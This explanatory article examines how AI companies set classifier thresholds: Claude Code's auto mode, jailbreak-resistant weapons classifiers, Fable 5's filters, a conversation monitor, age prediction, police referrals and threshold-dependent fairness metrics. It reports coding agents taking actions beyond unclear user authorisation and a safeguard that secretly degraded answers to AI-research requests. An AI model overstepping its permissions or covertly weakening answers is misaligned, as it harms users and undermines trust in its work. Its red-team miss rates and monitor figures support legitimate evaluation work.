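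Knowing the missing false alarm rates would probably not reverse the comparison. Users reject only about 3% of permission prompts, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, their false alarm rate can't be much above 3%. Auto mode's false alarm rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier test. So for clearly dangerous commands, auto mode seems to catch more and interrupt less, although these figures come from different people, commands and versions of the classifier.

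Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker because users choose between manual approval and auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But one Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is just as safe.

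Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, its miss rate on attacks Apollo invented fell from 12% to 7%. More information can improve the whole ROC curve, but the miss rate could also have fallen because the classifier blocked more of everything. We can't tell which happened without the false positive rates from before and after the change.

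### What happens when authorisation is unclear?

An independent test gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. They then judged each of the 253 actions by which the agent changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

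| | Should have blocked | Blocked | Should have allowed | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| File edits it did not judge | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

The overall false positive rate was 22 out of 111, or 19.8%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction".

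Part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Edits to files inside the project made up 36.8% of the actions, and auto mode allows these edits without sending them to the classifier, so a different threshold would not affect them. To close this part of the gap, the company would have to send more kinds of action to the classifier, which would slow down routine work.

Even among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. The test requests left unclear how far the user's permission extended, the question Anthropic had found the classifier judged worst. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had rejected an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they probably included more obvious oversteps.

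On these requests, the classifier's decisions were no better than chance. It blocked 29.7% of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Making it block more readily would probably stop many more of both. Asking the user would be more useful, since they know which targets they meant.

Neither miss rate predicts what a particular user will experience. Users should expect results closer to Anthropic's if they give precise instructions, and worse results if they give vague instructions about shared systems. The stress test dates from April 2026, before some of Anthropic's changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

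More information can help when no threshold separates safe commands from dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each command in an isolated container, shows its effects to a language model and undoes them if the model blocks the command. To measure false alarms, the researchers made a safe version of every dangerous task in one benchmark, with the same request and command but harmless effects. A classifier that reads only the request and command can't tell the two versions apart at any threshold. The new system blocked 1.0% of the safe versions and had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than the six existing systems in the comparison. It can undo only what happens inside the container, so the researchers also cut off the container's network access.

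### Decisions that the user can correct

OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT relies on users to correct some of its mistakes. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the person is active and their stated age to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If it predicts a minor, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI also applies these protections when it is not confident about someone's age, which amounts to a low threshold for treating a user as a minor.

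An adult misclassified as a teenager can restore full access by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. The person can keep using the account in the meantime. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting their age.

Correction reduces the harm of a false alarm only for people who can and will use it. Suppose an adult who stays in the teen version by mistake suffers a harm of 1, an adult who verifies their age suffers 0.1, and treating a minor as an adult causes a harm of 4. If every wrongly flagged adult verified, the threshold would be 0.024. If 30% did not, the average harm of a false alarm would be 0.37 and the threshold would be 0.085. The share who do not verify could be large. Verification is not available to every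 account, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults in teen mode see the check as an invasion of privacy.

The opposite error is much less likely to be corrected, because a teenager classified as an adult has little reason to complain. The news site The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be about 12 million people, based on the report's figure of roughly 100 million underage users a week. OpenAI can therefore learn something about its false alarms from verification requests, but almost nothing about its misses. It has to measure those on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows.

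## How have AI companies set thresholds for rare and grave harms?

Some harms are so rare and serious that a company cannot measure how many cases it misses or how much damage those cases would do. Anthropic has had to set thresholds for requests that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI has had to set them for signs that a user is planning to kill someone.

### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

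*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to stop people using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's input. Another scores the response after each token and stops it if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. An amateur would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is much less dangerous.

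The first version put security ahead of usability and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues accept that the refusal rate was too high to be practical. A retrained version covering the same weapons lowered the rate to about 1.74%.

For a later system that covers only chemical weapons, they used a form of the Neyman-Pearson rule. They tried different pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits on false alarms.

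| Harmless test data | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|
| WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations), several turns | 0.5 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| WildChat, single turn | 5% |
| OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals | 5 percentage points more than without the classifiers |

This method doesn't require developers to assign a value to the harm of a chemical attack, although the limits still imply one. The resulting system stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

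The half of the constitution that describes harmless content helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Training without it made them much worse at stopping jailbreaks under the same limits on false alarms. A classifier that mistakes ordinary chemistry for weapons work needs a higher threshold to stay within those limits, which lets more attacks through.

### Who received the false alarms?

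The average of 0.38 points hides large differences between kinds of question.

| Harmless material | False alarms from the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited ability to handle difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security. GPQA questions are harder than most of what chemists ask a chatbot, so the 3.4% is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use. But Claude already refused 3.6% of those conversations without the classifiers, so they almost doubled the refusals. Specialists therefore faced a much larger share of the errors than the average suggests.

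### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that replaced this design. A small classifier reads the language model's internal activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran the cascade for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without enforcing them. The cascade flagged five in 10,000 queries (0.05%), compared with 100 in 10,000 at the strictest threshold in the running example.

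The earlier 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured over conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate and compare the 0.05% with it, but their own tests of four systems give a fairer comparison.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found | Attackers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
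| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the oldest design and the final one. The researchers had set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, yet one refused almost twice as much real traffic as the other.

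A weakness counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Researchers found eight such weaknesses in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems, less than half the rate for the oldest system. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

The low flag rate makes the threshold much easier to defend. Suppose Claude receives ten million queries, the classifiers flag 5,000 of them, and only one of those comes from someone who could make a weapon. Anthropic would be refusing 4,999 harmless queries to stop that person, which many people would accept. At the first version's refusal rate, it would be refusing about 4.4 million. The 4,999 queries would still not come from a random sample of users, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the small classifier flagged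 harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### Why Claude Fable 5 switched models so often

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and building advanced AI. Fable 5 then refuses, or passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

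Harmless questions soon triggered the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" caused a switch the day after launch, although the question later received a normal answer. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the filters with standard cancer research terms.

Anthropic was cautious because, according to Understanding AI, Fable 5 without its filters would be as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public in April. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 With Trust-Based AI Access* reports that the company tuned the filters conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that the filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

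That 5% includes correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate. The figure and the complaints can both be accurate, although IlSoftware.it contrasts them. If 3% of sessions concerned biology, Fable 5 could switch models in all of them and the average across all sessions could still be below 5%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends starting with a very broad biology classifier on the grounds that making a classifier precise and hard to bypass takes time, and waiting would have delayed the model for everyone. This is a good argument for launching with the broad filter rather than delaying. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, and most other users gained. Switching a user to Opus 4.8 also does less harm than refusing, which justifies a lower threshold. But Anthropic could also have launched with a narrower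 filter, which would have served biologists better but missed more misuse, and the argument doesn't show that the broad filter was better than that.

The loudest criticism was about a different safeguard, which made Fable 5 give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a technical document published at launch. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics argued that the safeguard would hinder academic research and make it hard to trust the model's answers. Anthropic responded the next day by replacing the hidden change with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

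The visible switch reduces the harm of a false alarm even if the threshold stays the same. Users who see the message can reword the request, try another model or complain, and their complaints can reveal false alarms to the company. Without the message, users may rely on a worse answer without knowing it is worse.

Anthropic later relaxed several of the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If all the removed blocks were mistakes, at most about 15% of the original biology blocks were correct. We can't tell from the size of the cut whether the new filter also misses dangerous requests more often.

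Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards of the next version, released in September, produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, so the 60% figure overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also set up an access programme for biology with the US government. Vetting can lower the chance that a request is malicious, which would justify answering questions from approved researchers that the filter would block from other users.

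### What does Claude's 1% false positive rate mean?

Anthropic also uses a monitor that marks conversations for later review. It has run this system, called self-assessment, since June 2026 and publicised it that October. Business Today, an Indian magazine, reports that Claude writes a short assessment of each conversation immediately after responding, which can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment, and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

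On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may also miss harmful conversations. If the expensive classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations, for example, self-assessment would have caught only about 62% of them, plus any that it alone flagged.

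The 1% false positive rate is less clear, because Business Today doesn't specify what it is a percentage of. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali newspaper report, describes it as the share of safe conversations that the system wrongly flags. This is the usual definition, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that only 1% of flags are wrong.

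The following illustration shows how much the definition matters. It assumes one million conversations, with an invented prevalence of one harmful conversation in 10,000, and applies the 94% recall to all the harmful ones.

| | If 1% of safe conversations are flagged | If 1% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 94 | 94 |
| Safe conversations flagged | 9,999 | 1 |
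| Precision | 0.93% | 99% |

On the usual definition, reviewers would have to read about 107 flagged conversations to find one harmful one, because harmful conversations are so rare.

Flags with precision this low can still be useful if reviewers start with those that Claude marks as high priority and look for accounts with many flags. Prothom Alo reports that in August the system detected more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. If mistaken flags occurred at random in 1% of conversations, only about one in 300 users with 100 harmless conversations would collect five or more. In practice they would cluster, since a toxicologist who triggers one mistaken flag is likely to trigger others.

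Claude may also detect some harms it was not trained to look for. Prothom Alo describes a test in which researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and the system still detected 90% of these threats.

People whose harmless conversations are flagged get their answers as usual, but they may lose some privacy if staff read what they wrote. They aren't told about the flag, so they can't correct the mistake.

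### When should OpenAI tell the police?

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

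OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. By the time of the letter, in February 2026, the company could refer a user if there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also helped assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria.

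People who are planning violence may tell a chatbot about their anger without naming a place or a date. Reviewers who wait for those details will miss such people, however good the classifier is. The police can also check things that OpenAI can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened somebody before. A ban alone may achieve little. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

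Wrongful reports can do serious harm too. Police might arrive at the home of someone who was writing a crime novel or describing violent thoughts they would never act on. The visit could be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. If users learn that their conversations may reach the police, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts, including people whom ChatGPT might have directed to sources of help. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict with privacy and calls referrals "complex, challenging decisions".

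The choice between the old and new criteria depends on the extra referrals the new ones produce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old criteria led to 50 referrals a year, 10 of them about people who would otherwise attack someone, and the new criteria lead to 1,050, 20 of them about such people. The change adds 1,000 referrals, of which 990 are wrongful. If the police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about, the change would prevent five more attacks, with 198 additional wrongful reports for each one. That may be acceptable if a wrongful report usually leads to a phone call, but much less so if it leads to an armed raid.

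OpenAI can't work out the real numbers from one missed attacker. The letter doesn't give the number of other banned accounts that OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria. The company could estimate this by applying the criteria to a random sample of accounts it banned before the change. Without such a check, public pressure is likely to lower the bar for reporting, because a missed attacker makes national news, while a wrongly reported user may prefer to stay silent.

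O'Leary also promises that OpenAI will periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting violence. Lower thresholds would send more accounts to human reviewers and might catch attackers the classifiers now miss. A lower threshold would not have changed the outcome for the account banned in June 2025, because the automated system had already flagged it.

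## Which fairness metrics change with the threshold?

A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups, such as users who write in different languages or comments that mention different religions. Most of the common metrics compare decisions, so their values depend on the threshold as well as on the classifier. A few compare the classifier's scores instead, so they don't change with the threshold.

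### Definitions

In the table, *d* is 1 if the system flags an item, *y* is 1 if the item is harmful, *s* is the risk score and *G* is the group.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Formula | Computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flag rate | Pr(*d* = 1, given *G*) | Decisions |
| Equal opportunity | Recall | Pr(*d* = 1, given *y* = 1 and *G*) | Decisions |
| Equalized odds | Recall and false positive rate | The same, plus Pr(*d* = 1, given *y* = 0 and *G*) | Decisions |
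| Predictive parity | Precision | Pr(*y* = 1, given *d* = 1 and *G*) | Decisions |
| Calibration within groups | Share of harmful items at each score, which must match the score | Pr(*y* = 1, given *s* and *G*) = *s* | Scores |
| Equal group AUROC | Chance that a harmful item outscores a harmless one from the same group | AUROC, calculated within *G* | Scores |

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) defines demographic parity and predictive parity using the decision, and calibration within groups using the score. Definitions vary a little. For predictive parity, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) also requires the share of harmful items to be equal across groups among the items that the system does not flag.

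*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that equal opportunity is the part of equalized odds that requires equal recall across groups. The name suits lending or hiring, where people want the positive decision. In moderation, the positive decision is a flag, which users don't want, so a user with a harmless request has more reason to care about equal false positive rates than about equal recall.

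Exact equality between groups is rare, so auditors usually report the size of the gap. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, measures equalized odds as the larger of the recall gap and the false positive rate gap.

### Two groups, one calibrated score

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 requests in the running example come from group A and 2,000 from group B. The scores are calibrated in each group. For example, 100 requests in each group score 0.30, and 30 of them are harmful.

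| Risk score | Group A requests | Harmful | Group B requests | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,400 | 74 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 360 | 36 | 240 | 24 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| All | 8,000 | 248 | 2,000 | 112 |

Prevalence is 3.1% in group A and 5.6% in group B. The next table shows results for both groups at each of the four thresholds, with group A's figure first.

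| Threshold | Flag rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Recall (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0%, 1.0% | 0.10%, 0.11% | 29.0%, 16.1% | 90%, 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.75%, 3.0% | 0.41%, 0.95% | 43.5%, 37.5% | 77.1%, 70% |
| 0.3 | 3.0%, 8.0% | 1.32%, 4.66% | 55.6%, 64.3% | 57.5%, 45% |
| 0.1 | 7.5%, 20% | 5.5%, 16.1% | 70.2%, 85.7% | 29%, 24% |

Demographic parity holds only at a threshold of 0.9, so an auditor who checked flag rates there would find no difference between the groups. At 0.3, the same auditor would find that the system flags group B 2.7 times as often as group A, although the scores had not changed.

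The recall gap changes sign as the threshold falls. The system catches a larger share of the harmful requests from group A at 0.9 and 0.6, but a larger share of those from group B at 0.3 and 0.1. If the harmful requests are mostly attempts to harass members of the sender's own group, group B has weaker protection than group A at high thresholds and better protection at low thresholds, where it also has many more false alarms.

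Predictive parity also holds at 0.9, but only because every flagged request has the same score. At 0.3, the flags cover three different scores, and the mix differs between the groups. Requests that score 0.30 make up 100 of group B's 160 flags but only 100 of group A's 240, so group B's precision is lower. Benger and Ligett prove that a score calibrated in every group does not generally give predictive parity at a single threshold. By contrast, a single threshold always gives demographic parity if every group has the same score distribution, and equalized odds if every group has the same score distribution among harmful items and the same one among harmless items. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against treating calibration and equal precision as interchangeable, since calibration covers every score and precision covers only one yes-or-no decision.

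Even with 10,000 correctly labelled requests, an auditor could not be sure of all these gaps. *KAISEN* points out that the reliability of a recall gap depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, which here is 112. At a threshold of 0.6, group A's recall is 6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 17 points. At 0.3, group B's recall is almost 9 points higher, but this could also be due to chance. Only the recall gaps at 0.9 and 0.1 are large enough to distinguish from chance. False positive rates can be compared much more precisely because group B has 1,888 harmless requests. At 0.3, the gap of 3.3 points is accurate to within about one point.

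### Four reasons to judge the score separately

Petersen and colleagues give four reasons for assessing a risk score's fairness separately from that of the decisions based on it. One is that the threshold may be unknown in advance or change later. For example, Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of launch, so any gap in flag rates measured in June could have been different by August.

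Decision-based metrics also contain assumptions about how bad each type of error is. Someone who judges the running example by equal opportunity alone gives no weight to false alarms, and would prefer a threshold of 0.6 to 0.3 because the recall gap is smaller at 0.6. But if a miss is as bad as four false alarms, as assumed earlier, 0.3 is the better threshold overall.

Assessing the scores separately from the decisions also helps find the cause of a problem. If a classifier overestimates the risk of one group's requests, its developers need to correct the scores. If the scores are accurate and the groups still have different error rates, as in the example, collecting more training data to improve calibration will not help. The last reason is that there may be no formal decision rule to assess, since a moderator who reads a risk score alongside a complaint may weigh it differently each time.

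Petersen and colleagues propose that a fair score should be about equally informative for every group, meaning that it is similarly well calibrated and separates harmful items from harmless ones similarly well. In the example, calibration is perfect in both groups, but AUROC is 0.836 for group A and 0.886 for group B. The score ranks group B's requests better mainly because only 14% of B's harmful requests have the lowest score, compared with 30% of A's. Yet at a threshold of 0.3, harmless requests from group B are 3.5 times as likely as group A's to be wrongly flagged.

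Score-based metrics help compare classifiers and trace faults, but they can't show whether a deployed system treats people fairly, because people are affected by its decisions, not its scores. A user in group B whose harmless request is refused gains nothing from the higher AUROC. Petersen and colleagues make a similar point about scarce resources, such as places in a treatment programme. They compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the people who have the condition, and show that selecting by a well-calibrated score can over-represent a group at one threshold and under-represent it at another. In the running example, group B accounts for 31% of harmful requests, but 20% of flags at a threshold of 0.9 and 40% at 0.3.

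Calibration is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because standard estimates of calibration error tend to be higher for smaller groups, even when the scores are equally good. Among group B's 20 requests that score 0.90, the share that are harmful would typically differ from 90% by about 7 points through chance alone, compared with about 3 points for group A's 80 requests. Petersen and colleagues designed a measure that reduces this bias, but it still needs enough data from each group. When they compared 41 groups of young offenders in Catalonia, some with little more than 100 people in the test data, the results were too uncertain for reliable statements about fairness.

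A model's scores sometimes depend on the threshold used in training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a method that penalises unfair decisions during training. Developers must set the threshold before training starts, and a different threshold produces a model with different scores. On data about reoffending, the quality of the scores varied noticeably with the chosen threshold. An operator who later changes the threshold cannot assume that the fairness gains will remain.

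### What does group AUROC miss?

Group AUROC compares harmful and harmless items only within a group, so it can be high for every group even when the classifier scores one group's items too high for a shared threshold.

Suppose the classifier raised the score of each of group B's requests by one step, so that those at 0.01 scored 0.10, those at 0.10 scored 0.30, and so on, with the top 20 requests moving to 0.95. The order of group B's requests would not change, so its AUROC would stay at 0.886. But a threshold of 0.3 would flag 400 of group B's requests instead of 160, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 4.66% to 16.1%. Checking calibration within groups would reveal the error.

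Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, address this problem with AUCs that compare items across groups. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on classifiers of toxic comments, so their groups consist of comments that mention an identity, whoever wrote them. They call one such group the subgroup and all other comments the background, and they calculate three AUCs:

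- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the subgroup, as group AUROC does.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with non-toxic comments from the subgroup. A low value warns of false alarms in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments from the background with toxic comments from the subgroup. A low value warns of misses in the subgroup.

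With group B as the subgroup and group A as the background, the running example gives these results.

| Harmful requests from | Harmless requests from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.836 |
| B | B (subgroup AUC) | 0.886 |
| A | B (BPSN) | 0.807 |
| B | A (BNSP) | 0.914 |

The BPSN AUC is the lowest of the four because group B's harmless requests tend to score higher than group A's, which is consistent with group B's higher false positive rates. At low thresholds, the system rarely misses group B's harmful requests, as the high BNSP AUC suggests, but at a threshold of 0.9 it misses 84% of them.

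Borkan and colleagues used the cross-group AUCs to show a serious fault in an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. They tested it on about 77,000 simple sentences built from templates and 50 identity terms. For sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the classifier could tell toxic ones from harmless ones almost perfectly. But the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. No single threshold could have worked well for both kinds of sentence. For a later version, the developers added non-toxic training examples containing such words, and the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

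A score can have a low BPSN AUC without being faulty. In the running example, the cross-group AUCs differ by more than 0.1 even though the scores are calibrated in both groups, because more of group B's requests carry a moderate risk. Borkan and colleagues, however, wrote their test sentences to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless whatever identity they mentioned, so the word "homosexual" should not have raised the score of a harmless sentence.

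Borkan and colleagues also propose the average equality gap, which compares the scores of two groups separately for harmful and harmless items. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. In the example, the gap is 0.05 for harmless requests and only 0.01 for harmful ones. The second figure is misleadingly small because group A has the higher recall at two thresholds and group B at the other two, so the differences almost cancel out. The measure can detect a shift too small to affect the AUCs, but not one that changes direction between thresholds.

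*HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for detecting hate speech, calculates the three AUCs for each community mentioned in its posts and combines the results with a generalised mean. Plotting the scores is a useful check on all these summaries. *seeBias* (2025), a software tool for assessing fairness, plots the distribution of scores for each combination of group and outcome, which can reveal overestimated risk that is not obvious from ROC and calibration curves.

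### Sweeping the threshold

An auditor can also calculate the decision-based metrics at many thresholds. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) does this for FaceNet, a model that judges whether two photographs show the same person. As the threshold rose, the largest gap between groups in false positive rates fell towards zero, while the largest gap in miss rates rose towards one. Whether a higher threshold appears to make the system fairer therefore depends on which of these errors the auditor measures.

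The experiment shows how metrics can diverge, but it provides no evidence about discrimination because Alsayed divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names. Alsayed also gave no confidence intervals. The paper is inconsistent too, since one of its tables lists the gap in miss rates as low and fairly stable.

Alsayed's "Fairness Disagreement Index" is harder to trust. It averages how differently the metrics score and rank the groups, with 0 meaning full agreement, and it stayed between about 1.0 and 1.14 for FaceNet. But in the paper's table of representative results, accuracy, false positive rate and miss rate all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. Applying the index to that table gives 0.91 if high accuracy is treated like a high error rate, and 0.02 if accuracy is reversed first. The paper doesn't mention reversing it, so much of the reported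 disagreement may come from how the index is calculated.

Better evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have real demographic data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on patients from each of two hospitals. No classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups at either hospital. But at the shared threshold, 107 classifiers had a significant difference in false positive rates at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays that did not show the condition. At the other hospital, 54 classifiers did, with a median of 6.

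These 117 results are not independent, because the classifiers used only nine underlying image models and the same patients. Finding no significant differences in AUROC also doesn't prove that the groups' AUROCs were equal. Even so, an audit that relied on group AUROC would have missed most of what Lotfinia and colleagues found. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest recall, so the same threshold was in effect stricter for some groups than for others.

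The conclusion of a threshold sweep can depend on whether the auditor compares groups by the difference between their rates or by the ratio. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) used census records to study screening systems that raise an alert when a person matches a set number of attributes. The table compares the groups with the most and the fewest matches.

| Matches needed | False alerts, Asian-Pacific Islander men | False alerts, Black women | Difference | Ratio |
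|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 52.7 points | 4.1 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 32.1 points | 15.5 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 7.6 points | 107 |

Raising the threshold shrank the difference between the groups but made the ratio much larger. The difference is a better measure of how many extra people the system harms, while the ratio is a better measure of how unevenly it spreads the remaining harm. Ratios do not always grow with the threshold. In the running example, the ratio of the false positive rates falls from 3.5 at a threshold of 0.3 to almost 1 at 0.9.

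*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes that very high and very low thresholds can shrink the gaps between groups simply by giving everyone the same label. For example, a system that flags nothing satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

### How New York City audits scores without a cut-off

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools audited for bias. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, an employer can't use a tool if its last audit is more than a year old. When a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get that group's impact ratio.

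Some tools only give candidates a score, so the auditor has no decisions to count. For these tools, *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the same rules, uses the median score of the whole sample as a cut-off. A category's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above the median, and the auditor divides this rate by the highest category's rate to get its impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, so women have an impact ratio of 0.82. Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, but there are only 12 of them, three of whom scored above the median.

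The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, the figure in the "four-fifths rule", which *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) traces to federal guidelines on employee selection. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) suggests that the city chose the impact ratio because an auditor can calculate it from a tool's ordinary use, without knowing which candidates would have done the job well. Because the ratio doesn't take job performance into account, it can't show whether the tool assesses candidates accurately.

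The median rule tests demographic parity only at the threshold that selects half of the applicants. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows how two groups can pass this test but be selected at very different rates at other thresholds. Suppose both groups have an average score of 50, but the standard deviation is 2 in the first group and 18 in the second. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60, it will choose about 29% of the second group and practically nobody from the first. With a cut-off of 40, it will choose practically all of the first group and 71% of the second.

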